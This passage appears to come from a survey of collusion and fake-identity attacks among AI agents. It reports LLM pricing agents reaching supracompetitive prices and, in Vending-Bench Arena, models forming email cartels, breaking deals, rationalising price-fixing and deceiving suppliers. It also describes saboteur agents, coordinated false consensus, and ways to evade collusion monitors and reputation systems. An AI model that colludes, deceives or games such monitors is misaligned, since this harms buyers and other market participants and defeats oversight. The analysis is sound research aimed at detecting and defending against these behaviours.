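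Krishanamachari and Rajesh call the group a Sybil clique, but they did not test what happens when one principal keeps adding names. By default, AgentRank-UC gives every name the same baseline score, whereas EigenTrust gives its baseline only to pre-trusted peers. Suppose 100 honest agents call only one another, and an attacker registers 900 names that also call only one another. AgentRank-UC's formulas then give the attacker 90 percent of both the usage and competence scores. Krishanamachari and Rajesh propose giving verified agents a larger baseline and limiting the influence of new names at first, which should reduce the attacker's share.

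### When the other side can adapt

None of these simulations lets attackers invent new strategies or defenders change the rules in response. Kamvar and colleagues partly compensated by designing attacks that avoided the weaknesses of earlier ones. For example, their spies avoided the distrust that peers earned by serving bad files.

In the tournaments, people adapted between events even though their programs did not. After the 2004 result, many more researchers entered teams, and representatives of different teams took three of the top four places in the noise-free 2005 event. The Southampton group won the noisy event that year, partly because its code was more reliable.

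The result could change much more if players adapted during a tournament. If outsiders shared records of past games, learned the leader's opening moves and always defected against it, the leader would get about 1 point a round from each outsider instead of 2.245. By the simpler formula above, helpers would then have to make up 35 percent of its opponents instead of 6 percent. The team could respond by changing its code, and the outsiders would have to learn the new one.

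Goodman (2018), in *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels*, studied a team version of the tournament with Q-learning agents. The agents had no separate channel for messages, so they had to coordinate through their moves in the game.

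## Experiments: learning agents that form cartels

Like Goodman's Q-learners, competing pricing programs usually can't exchange messages, so they can coordinate only through the prices they set. Experiments show that simple learning agents can reach high prices this way, and that language-model agents can reach them much faster. When language-model agents also have email, some propose cartels outright. But *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) reports a market where similar agents undercut one another until most went bankrupt.

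### Q-learners that punish price cuts

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning agents set prices for competing firms. In the update rule given earlier, the situation s was the set of prices from the last round, the action a was the firm's next price, and the reward r was its profit. Because s includes the rival's last price, an agent can learn to respond to a price cut, although the rule doesn't specify this response. With two firms and 15 possible prices, there are 225 pairs of last prices and 15 possible next prices for each pair, so each agent has 3,375 estimates to learn. The agents typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn them.

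Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, later put language models in the same market. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. On the scale Fish and colleagues use, firm 1 sells

q₁ = 100 e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the 1 in the denominator stands for people who buy nothing. The 0.25 reflects how different the products are. If it were smaller, more buyers would switch for a small difference in price.

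If each firm sets its best price given the other's, both charge 1.47 and earn 22.3 per round. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.92 and earn 33.7 from each. The usual measure of collusion is the profit gain, which places the firms' average profit π between these two levels:

profit gain = (π − 22.3) / (33.7 − 22.3)

A profit of 28 per firm is a gain of 0.5. The agents in Calvano and colleagues' experiments mostly achieved average gains between 0.7 and 0.9.

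They did so even though each agent could have earned more for one round by cheating. If one firm charges 1.92 and the other cuts its price to 1.66, the firm that cuts its price earns 41.2 and the other earns only 20. Under the earlier condition on the discount factor, the threat of permanent competition is enough to prevent this if δ is at least 0.39.

To test whether the agents had learned such a threat, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled and then forced one agent to cut its price. The other agent cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. The agents had learned to punish a price cut with a temporary price war, similar to the one in Green and Porter's model, without any instruction to do so.

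### Collusion or poor learning

Critics have argued that high prices can also come from agents that haven't learned enough about their market. A basic Q-learner revises only the estimate for the price it has just charged. Suppose both firms charge 1.92 and one tries 1.66. If the rival stays at 1.92, the firm earns 41.2 and learns that cutting its price is profitable. But if the rival also tries 1.66 in that round, each earns only 29.2, and the firm learns that cutting is a mistake. An agent that experiments less as training goes on may never correct that estimate.

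According to Karten and colleagues, work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes shows that design choices alone can determine whether prices end up near the competitive level or the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues cite the finding by Asker et al. that just telling Q-learners that demand falls as price rises can substantially change the outcome.

The forced price cut is the best evidence against this criticism, because an agent that had failed to discover low prices would have no particular reason to punish a rival for charging one. Other researchers have found collusive outcomes when Q-learners set quantities or bid in auctions, so the result doesn't depend on one market. It may still depend on Q-learning, which all of these experiments used.

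A high price harms buyers equally whatever its cause. Fish and colleagues therefore define algorithmic collusion broadly, as any outcome above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without human design. But the right remedy depends on the cause. Better exploration should lower prices that result from poor learning, but it might make collusion more reliable among agents that punish one another.

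There is also the practical objection that a firm would lose money during a long training period and that a competitor could exploit the trained algorithm. Language models avoid the first problem because they are already trained when a firm adopts them.

### Language models in the same market

Fish and colleagues gave each firm a copy of GPT-4, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. In every round, the model received the prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, along with notes it had written for itself in the previous round. The researchers did not give it the demand formula or tell it that its rival was a program, and nothing in its instructions suggested colluding or punishing.

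Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions. One told the model to explore different strategies but avoid anything that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to consider risky or aggressive experiments and said that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. They ran 21 games of 300 rounds with each version and averaged the last 50 rounds.

Both versions led to prices and profits above the competitive level. With the first, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits were close to the maximum. When asked, the agents with these instructions also answered that lower prices sell more. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and for firms that use different kinds of pricing agent.

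Fish and colleagues split the agents' written plans into 88,419 sentences to learn why prices stayed high. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers returned to an early round of a finished game, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and had it set a new price. The price rose by 0.039 on average, which is small compared with the monopoly markup of 0.92. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. Erasing the notes can't explain both changes, because the researchers did it in both tests and the prices moved in opposite directions.

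The agents also reacted to each other's prices. Under the first instructions, when a rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent cut its own by about 0.01 on average in the next round, and the effect then faded over several rounds. Under the second instructions, the reaction was about a fifth as large. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a system of rewards and punishments.

However, the average reaction looks too weak to deter cheating. If it applied equally to large cuts, a firm that permanently lowered its price from 1.92 to 1.66 would eventually lead its rival to lower its own to about 1.87. The cheating firm would then earn about 39 per round, well above the 33.7 from colluding. Agents might respond more strongly to a large cut than this average suggests. If they don't, the high prices depend on agents wrongly predicting a price war, or on their not trying a lower price for long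 enough to find out. In that case, an agent that experimented more could break the cartel.

### Dividing the market

Firms can also collude by staying out of one another's markets. Banchio and Mantegazza found in 2022 that Q-learners bidding for several items can end up dividing the items between them. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that language-model agents can divide markets in a similar way without being told to. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, each agent chose how much of each of several goods to supply, and agents could come to dominate particular goods.

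Suppose there are two separate copies of the two-firm market from the theory of cartels, and both firms can sell in each. If they compete in both, each firm earns 32 per round. If they divide the markets and each takes one, each earns 36, the same as if they had shared both markets and restricted output.

A firm that enters its partner's market earns an extra 9 for one round, twice the 4.5 it could gain by cheating in both shared markets. The minimum discount factor is therefore 0.69 instead of 0.53. But the partner can detect the breach with certainty, because it should see no rival sales in its market. In the earlier example with shared markets, imperfect monitoring raised the minimum to 0.74. Dividing the market can therefore be the easier form of collusion when partners can't observe each other's output well.

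### Cartels by email in Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation, Vending-Bench Arena, in which language models operate competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. Unlike the agents of Fish and colleagues, these models can email one another, so they can make explicit agreements. In early 2026, Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that a later model, Opus 4.8, still took part in cartels, but less than earlier models did.

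In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 competed with Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in five games. Fable 5 initiated every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, and GPT-5.5 never accepted one. Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was unethical and illegal even in a simulation, but later in the same game considered presenting an agreement as "market stabilization". Fable 5 finished behind both other models.

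Andon Labs then ran 24 games in other business simulations, and cartels formed in 9 of 12 with Fable 5 and 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Andon Labs found that email volume wasn't the whole explanation, because coordination emails also made up more than twice as large a share of Fable 5's emails.

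A later series put Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. According to Inc. Russia, Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six games. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost them $1.50. After the others agreed, it charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales dropped to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 matched the lower price. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management about Opus 5 and asked for a fine or disqualification.

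Over the series, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 also tried to divide the market by type of product. It offered competitors wholesale discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. These were attempts to form cartels, but the number of broken agreements suggests that many of them didn't last. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5's average balance as $11,182. That figure matches its score in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where each model runs a machine alone, so it may not be evidence that this behaviour was profitable.

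Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published that September, reports that these more recent models did not collude in any of four Arena games. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games and finished with an average of $10,530, while the other two averaged about $8,000. The lack of collusion is encouraging, but four games are weak evidence. If cartels formed in a third of all games, there would still be about a one in five chance of seeing none in four. All three models also deceived their suppliers, so avoiding collusion did not reflect general honesty.

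### A market where firms undercut one another

Karten and colleagues built a market called The Crash, where five language-model firms sell an identical product for 365 simulated days. Each day a firm sets a price and decides how much stock to buy at $1 a unit. An average of 30 buyers arrive, and each looks at a few randomly chosen firms and buys from the cheapest. Firms can't send messages. A firm that runs out of cash leaves the market permanently.

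When each buyer compared three firms, 87 percent of the firms run by Google's Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, as did 67 percent of those run by GPT 5.4. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Each percentage covers 15 firms across three games. Sonnet's firms avoided a price war and settled at an average price of $1.94. In the other two markets, the average ended at $3.42 and $3.69, because price wars had left the survivors with little or no competition.

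Firms undercut one another in The Crash but not in Fish and colleagues' market, probably partly because a small price cut attracts more customers in The Crash. If both firms in Fish and colleagues' market charge 1.92, a firm that cuts its price by 0.01 sells only about 2.5 percent more. In The Crash, the products are identical, so even the smallest difference in price can decide where a buyer goes. The table shows the share of buyers each firm gets if all five charge different prices.

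| Firms each buyer compares | Cheapest | Second | Third | Fourth | Most expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If five firms charge the same price and each buyer compares three of them, a firm that cuts its price by a cent triples its sales. Among the vending machines in the Arena, Opus 5 similarly lost all its water sales over a one-cent price difference.

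Firms in The Crash also can't survive a long price war. They start with $500 and pay $2 a day in overhead, plus a daily tax of 5 percent of their cash. A firm that sells nothing, or sells only at cost, runs out of money after about 51 days. If the five firms share the buyers equally, each has to charge at least $1.33 to cover its overhead, so a firm can fail even if it never sells below cost. In the market of Fish and colleagues, firms can't go bankrupt, so they have time to return to high prices after a price war. Bankruptcy also gives firms in The Crash a reason to start a price war, because the survivors can then raise their prices.

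The Crash has five firms instead of two, which makes collusion harder in theory, and each firm sees only three days of its own history instead of up to 100 rounds. No experiment has varied each of these features separately, so their individual effects are uncertain. Sonnet's firms survived under rules that ruined most of the others, so the choice of model also matters.

Karten and colleagues varied the number of firms each buyer compares and replaced some firms with "stabilizing" ones, which were instructed to hold their price above cost and not to follow competitors down. When buyers saw only one firm, three stabilizing firms out of five were enough to keep bankruptcies at or below 20 percent for all three models. When buyers compared three firms, more than 80 percent of Gemini and GPT firms still failed with three stabilizing firms, but only 7 percent of Gemini firms failed with five. When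 buyers compared all five, at least 65 percent of firms failed for every model, even when all five were stabilizing. This makes sense given the table, since four firms can hold a sensible price and still get no customers if the fifth is slightly cheaper.

Karten and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to stabilise the market. Prices settled near $2, and the survival rate of the competing firms without stabilising instructions rose from zero to 68 percent.

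A competition authority might describe these results differently, since giving five firms the same instruction not to follow a price cut is close to making a price-fixing agreement for them. In stable markets with stabilizing firms, prices ranged from 1.45 to 2.69 times the unit cost, more than firms with equal sales would need to cover their overhead. Karten and colleagues count a firm's survival and profit as signs of a healthy market, whereas Fish and colleagues treat profits above the competitive level as harm to buyers. Some restraint on price cutting may be worth its cost to buyers if the alternative is a monopoly, but a price of $1.94 isn't enough to tell whether firms are preventing a collapse or overcharging.

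### Alliances outside markets

An alliance can also form in a game where one player's gain is always another's loss. Suppose three players each have a chip, which they can give to another player or throw away. They choose at the same time, and whoever ends up with the most chips wins a prize of 1, split equally in a tie. If all three throw their chips away, each gets 1/3. If two of them swap chips while the third throws its chip away, the two get 1/2 each and the third gets nothing.

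But each ally does better by accepting its partner's chip and throwing its own away, because it then wins the whole prize. If both do this, they are back to 1/3 each. The alliance is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma for its two members, even though the game is purely competitive. If they play repeatedly and abandon the alliance after a breach, it can last when δ is at least 0.75.

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Anthony and colleagues, 2020) showed that ordinary reinforcement learning agents fail to form alliances in games with this kind of dilemma. When the agents could make binding contracts with one another, they learned to form and enforce alliances. Pricing agents, by contrast, learned to collude without contracts. One likely reason is that they could see each other's last prices and learn to punish price cuts, whereas an agent that learns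 only from its own immediate losses soon stops giving away chips.

Contracts of this kind could support a norm of restraint in a commons, but they would support a cartel equally well. The vending agents had no means of enforcing an agreement. With binding contracts, GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't have undercut the minimum price it had proposed. A designer who gives agents such contracts may therefore want to limit what the contracts cover, for example by allowing agreements about delivery but not about prices charged to others.

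### Remedies for price cartels

Changing the instructions is the simplest remedy. In experiments by Fish and colleagues, mentioning the benefits of undercutting lowered prices, but they remained above the competitive level. Neither version of the instructions prohibited collusion, so the experiments did not test a ban. Fable 5's behaviour suggests that a ban might not be reliable, since it ruled out price-fixing in its own notes and later pursued it. Asking a model how it would behave isn't much help either, since ChatGPT answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a seller to collude.

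A firm that wants to avoid collusion could test its pricing agent in a simulated market before using it. With the method of Fish and colleagues, the firm could compare instructions to see which raise prices. A low price in such a test would be limited evidence that the agent won't collude, because in the real market it might meet different rivals or, as in the Arena, be able to message them.

Monitoring has little effect without penalties. Agents in the Arena could report one another to the management, but the management never intervened, so an accused agent faced no penalty. In the two-firm market of Fish and colleagues, each firm earns 11.4 more per round under full collusion than under competition. If an authority detects collusion in one round out of five, the fine has to be more than 57, or five rounds of extra profit, to make colluding less profitable than competing.

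Cartels are much easier to detect when agents negotiate by email than when they coordinate only through prices, because the messages record both the agreement and who proposed it. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, where agents coordinated through prices alone, about one in every 370 sentences in their plans mentioned a price war, and most of those expressed only a wish to avoid one. Fining firms whenever prices are high would not require such evidence, but it would also punish firms whose costs had risen.

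An authority could instead repeat the test of Calvano and colleagues by having a seller under its control cut its price and watching how the others respond. Retaliation alone wouldn't prove collusion, because competing firms also lower their prices when a rival does. It would be more suspicious if the other sellers cut their prices below the level that was best for them and later raised them together.

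A platform can change the rules of its market without anyone having to prove that sellers made an agreement. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies online platforms that show a seller to more buyers if it cuts its price, which makes cheating on a cartel more attractive. In its simulations with Q-learners, rules that also depended on sellers' past behaviour could lower prices where simpler rules might not.

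The Crash shows how such a rule could go too far. If each buyer sees only one firm, little stops firms from keeping prices high, but when buyers compared all five, most firms went bankrupt. A platform that wants to use comparison against cartels therefore also has to consider how long sellers can survive without customers and how easily new sellers can replace those that fail.

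## Experiments: fake identities and coordinated groups among language-model agents

In The Crash, all the firms sold the same product, so buyers only had to compare prices. Karten and colleagues also built a used-car market, the Lemon Market, where buyers learn a car's quality only after paying. One principal sells bad cars there under several names.

One principal using several fake identities can look, to an outside observer, like several principals colluding or like honest agents repeating what an attacker has told them. A platform has to respond differently to each case, because suspending one fake identity does little if the principal can register another, and suspending a misled agent punishes a victim.

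### The Lemon Market

Twelve sellers offer cars to twelve buyers over 50 steps. In each step, a buyer sees up to five random listings, each with a description, a price and the seller's reputation, and can buy at most one car. After a purchase, the buyer can vote on whether the description was accurate. A seller's reputation is the share of upvotes among its last ten votes.

A buyer's gain is the car's value minus the price, where the value is $50,000 times the car's quality on a scale up to 1. A poor car has a quality of 0.1 and is worth $5,000, so a buyer that pays $45,000 for one described as mint loses $40,000.

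The fraudulent principal runs 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the twelve sellers, each under a different name. It sells poor cars as better ones under all of these names, and varies the writing style between them so that the listings don't look alike. When a name's reputation falls below 0.3, the principal replaces it with a new one that starts at 0.8, which is a form of whitewashing.

When the principal ran three fake identities, or 25 percent of the sellers, it earned less than 5 percent of all revenue, whichever of three leading models acted as the buyers. Its share rose to 10 to 17 percent when it ran nine, or 75 percent of the sellers. Ordinary buyers were therefore already avoiding most of the fraud. They also traded less as the number of fake identities grew, with bids falling from about 10 per step with three to 6 with nine.

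Karten and colleagues attribute the fall in trade to buyers rejecting suspicious listings. But the market always has twelve sellers, so raising the number of fake identities from three to nine also cuts the number of honest sellers from nine to three. If each seller lists one car, a buyer that sees five listings will then find none from an honest seller about one time in six. Some trade would probably have disappeared even without fraud, and measuring how much would require a market with three honest sellers and no fake ones.

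Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations while those of the fake identities fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but buyers didn't use this difference consistently. A fake seller's reputation also falls only after it cheats someone. Buyers that refuse a suspicious car don't rate the seller, so a fake seller that every careful buyer avoids keeps its reputation of 0.8 until a careless buyer buys from it.

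### Instructing and training the buyers

The simplest defence was a set of instructions called the Skeptical Guardian. The instructions give buyers the normal price range for each level of quality and warn that some sellers lie. They also tell buyers to weigh the description against the seller's reputation and their own past purchases, and to wait if nothing is good value. With six fake identities and Gemini 3 Flash as the buyers, the instructions cut the principal's share of revenue by about 30 percent without much effect on the number of bids. Buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even. Buyers can't use the price ranges to detect a seller that describes a poor car as mint and charges the normal mint price, so they still depend on reputation and experience.

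Karten and colleagues then trained Qwen 3.5 9B, the small model they also trained for The Crash, to act as a guardian. Its detection rate rose only from 88 to 92 percent and ranged from 87 to 95 percent during training, so the improvement is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. However, the number of fake identities rose from three to about seven during training, which made the task harder and may have hidden some improvement.

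A buyer can also get a high detection rate by buying little. If a fake listing counts as detected whenever the buyer declines it, a buyer that picks one of five listings at random detects 80 percent of the fakes, and one that never buys detects them all. The trained guardian bought from honest sellers at a rate of 17 to 33 percent, so it didn't refuse everything. But a market full of such cautious buyers might have little fraud mainly because few sales took place. The training doesn't show whether this would happen, because it put one guardian among eleven untrained buyers.

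The guardian also trained against a fixed copy of the original model, so the fraudster never learned to get past it. A fraudster that could adapt might sell good cars until its reputation was high enough to cheat on an expensive one. In the Lemon Market, only the fraudster brings in new names during the game, so a buyer could safely learn to distrust every new name. The fraudster might be harder to spot in a market with honest newcomers. The evidence from untrained buyers is also limited, with three runs for each combination of settings.

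The guardian looks for patterns across listings, but it only has to avoid bad cars, so it doesn't need to distinguish six independent fraudsters from one fraudster with six names. To stop the fraud, a platform also has to find out who controls the names.

### Eight sets of trading rules

A platform can protect buyers by changing how trades take place. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares eight sets of rules in a market where 18 agents, all run by the language model DeepSeek-V3, barter three goods. Each agent can make only one of the goods. It loses 1 for each unit it makes and gains 3 for each unit of the other two goods it consumes, so an agent that makes two units, swaps them for two of the others and consumes those gains 4 overall. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, refuse it, or defect by taking the goods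 and delivering nothing. A fifth of all stored goods spoils every round, which discourages hoarding.

Disruptive agents that always defect joined the market in stages. There were none for the first 50 rounds, 4 from round 51, 8 from round 101, and 16 from round 151, when they made up 47 percent of the market. The table gives the utility of the average honest agent. Agents could exchange messages in all eight conditions.

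| Condition | Rule | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | If both sides of a trade delegate it to a neutral program, neither can defect | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents see reputations, and can cut links to defectors and ask for new partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance | A monitor warns, then fines, then suspends agents with suspicious trading records | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
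| Communication only | No further rule | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracting | Two agents can sign a contract with a penalty of 6 for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Global reputation | Everyone sees a score based on each agent's past trades | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Judicial | A victim pays 1 to complain, and a guilty agent pays 5, of which the victim gets 3 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent can pay 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

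Mediation did best, and honest agents used it for 58 percent of their trades. Agents that use it give up only the chance to defect. Contracts offer similar protection but take more steps, and agents often refused them or let them expire. Agents also breached 21 percent of the contracts that came due. They made 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 8,330 with mediation and 12,563 with communication alone.

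Much of the ranking existed before any disruptive agent arrived. In the first 50 rounds, honest agents had a utility of 189 under costly sanctions, compared with 318 under communication alone, so the sanctions lowered utility even when nobody was attacking. How well each rule resisted the attack is less clear. Between the first and last 50 rounds, utility fell by 11 percent under communication alone, stayed about the same under governance and rose by 13 percent under mediation. But agents may also have become better traders over time, and Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, with no 200-round market without disruptive agents for comparison.

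The reputation rule starts every agent with a perfect score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.9 after each defection, so six defections lower it only to 0.53. If a disruptive agent could then return under a new name, it would have a perfect score again. Governance could have a similar weakness, because its monitor judges each name separately. Two of its warning signs are defecting on more than 40 percent of recent trades and defecting three times on the same partner in five rounds. A principal could avoid both by spreading its defections over enough names. The disruptive agents in the experiment never changed names or coordinated, so it did not test either rule against this attack.

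The judicial rule checks complaints against a complete public record of trades, so a false accusation of defection fails and the accuser pays a fine. False reports are more dangerous in a fishery where nobody has such a record.

### Saboteurs that turn honest agents against one another

Ng and Shen next replaced the simple defectors with saboteurs run by the same language model, and rewrote the saboteurs' instructions several times to find the most damaging attack on mediation. The saboteurs shared the aim of making honest agents worse off and knew who their allies were. Although they appeared to be as many as 16 separate traders, they acted as if one principal controlled them all.

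The strongest of six versions reduced honest agents' total utility by 13.3 percent compared with the simple defectors. Its saboteurs made attractive offers that they never honoured and sent private messages to make honest partners suspicious of each other. The messages cited real trades but added unverifiable claims about motives. In the first 50 rounds of the attack, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367.

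Mediation should have limited the damage, because an agent that distrusts its partner can still trade safely if both delegate to the mediator. But mediation only protects trades that agents attempt. Someone who saw only the trading record might conclude that honest agents were avoiding one another because they had cheated one another.

Ng and Shen describe mediation as robust because honest agents' utility stayed positive under attack. This criterion is easy to meet, since utility also stayed positive under every other rule with 16 simple defectors. They optimised the attack only against mediation, so it is unknown whether another rule, such as network rewiring, would have withstood it better. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the first version of the saboteurs *raised* honest agents' utility by 14 percent, and with one run per version, chance could explain differences of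 this size.

The agents also chose the mediator's rules by vote in round 1, before any saboteurs had arrived. A principal with enough identities at the start might have voted for rules that protected its victims less.

### Groups that fake agreement

When agents work together on a question, a coordinated minority can mislead the rest without making any trades. Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *GroupGuard*, studied teams of five language-model agents, two of them attackers, that discussed maths, general-knowledge and programming problems for up to three rounds. They tested three kinds of coordinated behaviour:

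- In false consensus, the attackers endorse each other's wrong answer and question anyone who disagrees.
- In targeted suppression, they keep criticising one agent, whether or not it is right.
- In group exclusion, they reject everything that outsiders propose.

The coordinated attacks led the team to a wrong answer in 43 to 54 percent of cases on average, depending on the model and the attack. Two attackers that did not coordinate succeeded in 27 to 47 percent of cases. Coordination made less difference with Qwen3-235B, one of the three models, where the best uncoordinated attack succeeded in 47 percent of cases and the coordinated attacks in 48 to 54 percent.

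The GroupGuard defence works in three stages. First, a language-model auditor labels each message as support, questioning or information, and looks for agents that support one another unusually often or direct their criticism in a suspicious pattern. The system then gives the suspects multiple-choice questions that malicious and honest agents tend to answer differently. If an agent's answers confirm the suspicion, the system permanently blocks that agent's messages to the others.

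GroupGuard's average detection accuracy ranged from 71 to 88 percent. A rival method, G-Safeguard, was usually within three percentage points but, unlike GroupGuard, needs training data. After GroupGuard isolated the attackers, teams recovered most of their accuracy. Teams running on DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, returned to 94 percent after a false-consensus attack.

The questions matter because honest agents can produce the same pattern of messages as colluders. Three agents that have found the right answer will naturally endorse one another and challenge the two that haven't. Monitoring messages alone was 63 percent accurate against false consensus, and adding the questions raised accuracy to 83 percent. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could learn to imitate honest discussion.

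An accuracy figure doesn't show how often a defence accuses honest groups. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) proposes a stricter test that includes honest groups that look collusive. In these groups, agents either coordinate honestly in private or refuse instructions to collude. The test sets the monitor's threshold to allow at most one false alarm per hundred episodes with these groups, then counts how many colluding groups the monitor catches.

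The false alarm rate matters most when collusion is rare. Suppose one group in a hundred contains colluders and a monitor catches 85 percent of those groups. If it also accuses 15 percent of honest groups, only about one alarm in 18 is correct. If it accuses only 1 percent of honest groups, almost half of its alarms are correct.

### Honest agents that adopt a false answer

A false answer may also spread through a group without much collusion. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten language-model agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds while zero, one or three attackers argued for the same false answer. After each round, they privately asked every honest agent for its answer. Without an attacker, 0.6 percent of honest agents ended with the false answer, compared with 44.8 percent with one attacker and 60.5 percent with three.

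A single identity was therefore enough to cause most of the damage. If the group had voted at the end, one attacker and the honest agents it had misled would have cast about five of the ten votes on average, and three attackers and the agents they had misled would have cast about seven. Limiting the attacker to one identity would help, but almost half of the honest agents would still be misled.

With three attackers, honest agents privately gave the false answer after 52 percent of the turns in which they could have responded to it, but publicly endorsed it in only 20 percent of those turns. They often changed the subject or hedged. Agents that still knew the right answer openly rejected the false one in only 62 percent of their turns. A monitor that reads only messages would therefore miss many of the misled agents, and could mistake those that repeat the falsehood for attackers.

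### Reputation for a particular skill

A platform can send each task to the agent with the best record instead of asking a whole group. A single overall score is a poor guide if one agent is good at handling payments and another at managing a phone. But an agent may have done few tasks of a given kind, so the platform may also count its results on related ones. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit the use of related results.

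Suppose an agent has done n tasks that need the skill in question, with an average result of r between 0 and 1, and m tasks that need a related skill, with an average of s. Its score is

(n r + β m s) / (n + β m)

where β sets how much the related tasks count. With β = 0.1, an agent that averages 0.8 on ten phone tasks and 0.95 on twenty note-taking tasks scores 0.825 for phone tasks. An attacker that has done one note-taking task perfectly and no phone tasks scores 0.1/0.1, or 1. The score stays at 1 whatever the value of β, as long as it is above zero, and however many note-taking tasks the attacker does. Limiting either of them therefore doesn't help.

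Xia and Wang calculated the effect of adding such an attacker to published results for 14 real language-model agents. Choosing agents by skill instead of by overall score had raised the average result from 0.74 to 0.78. With the attacker added, the platform sent it all the phone tasks, and the gap in true ability between the best agent for the job and the chosen agent rose from 0 to 0.94. The attack worked equally well if the attacker used a fresh name or divided its note-taking record among up to six names. It failed when the attacker also had some genuine, poor results on phone tasks.

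These attackers followed fixed profiles, so the experiment did not test whether a language model would discover the attack. Checking that records were genuine would not have stopped them, because they really had done the note-taking tasks well.

The only defence that worked was to ignore an agent's results on related tasks until it had attempted at least one task that needs the skill itself. This reduced the gap to zero. The attacker could still get around the rule by failing one phone task on purpose and then making up for it with 64 perfect note-taking tasks. The rule also disadvantages honest newcomers, because a capable agent gets no credit for related work until somebody gives it a first phone task.

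Using many names may make the rule easier to beat. Suppose an incompetent agent completes one phone task in ten by luck. If its principal enters it once under each of ten names, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds. That name then has a perfect record, and the principal can abandon the others. Xia and Wang do not claim that their rule is Sybil-proof.

### Agents that rank one another's answers

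In some systems, the agents judge the quality of the work themselves. Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, describe their company's network of language models, in which each model answers a question and then compares pairs of answers from others. The network gives every answer a quality score q, chosen so that the probability of answer A beating answer B is as close as possible to

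q_A / (q_A + q_B)

Comparisons from models with good records count for more. In a test with 35 models, the network correctly answered 85.9 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 68.7 percent for a majority vote among the same models.

No model can rank its own answer, but a principal with several names could have them favour one another. The network makes this harder by requiring each new name to pass a series of test questions. It also gives less weight to one name's rankings of another if they place the other in the top half too often. With 35 models, an average answer should be in the top half about 51 percent of the time, and the penalty starts at 62 percent. At the low end of the typical range of penalty strengths, a name that always places another in the top half keeps only 2 percent of its weight when ranking that other name.

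Larin and colleagues report that extra identities never produced a net gain in simulations if the penalty for mutual support was strong enough and the entry tests took far more resources than taking part afterwards. The tests deter a principal from adding identities, but they don't deter collusion among principals with one identity each, who would have to pass them anyway. Only the penalty affects these principals, and they can avoid it by favouring one another 60 percent of the time.

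The penalty can also reduce the weight of models that judge honestly. If a model's answers deserve a place in the top half 80 percent of the time, an honest judge that ranks them there keeps only 16 percent of its weight. Comparing each judge with other judges of the same model would be fairer, because honest judges should agree about a strong model, while colluders would rate a weak one higher than the other judges do.

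Larin and colleagues found that accuracy stayed above 70 percent when up to 30 percent of the models gave random or hostile rankings. That is below the classical limit of one third bad participants, although they present the network as exceeding it. A longer attack could do more damage, because a model's record depends partly on how often it agrees with the final ranking. If attackers controlled enough rankings, honest models that disagreed would gradually lose influence.

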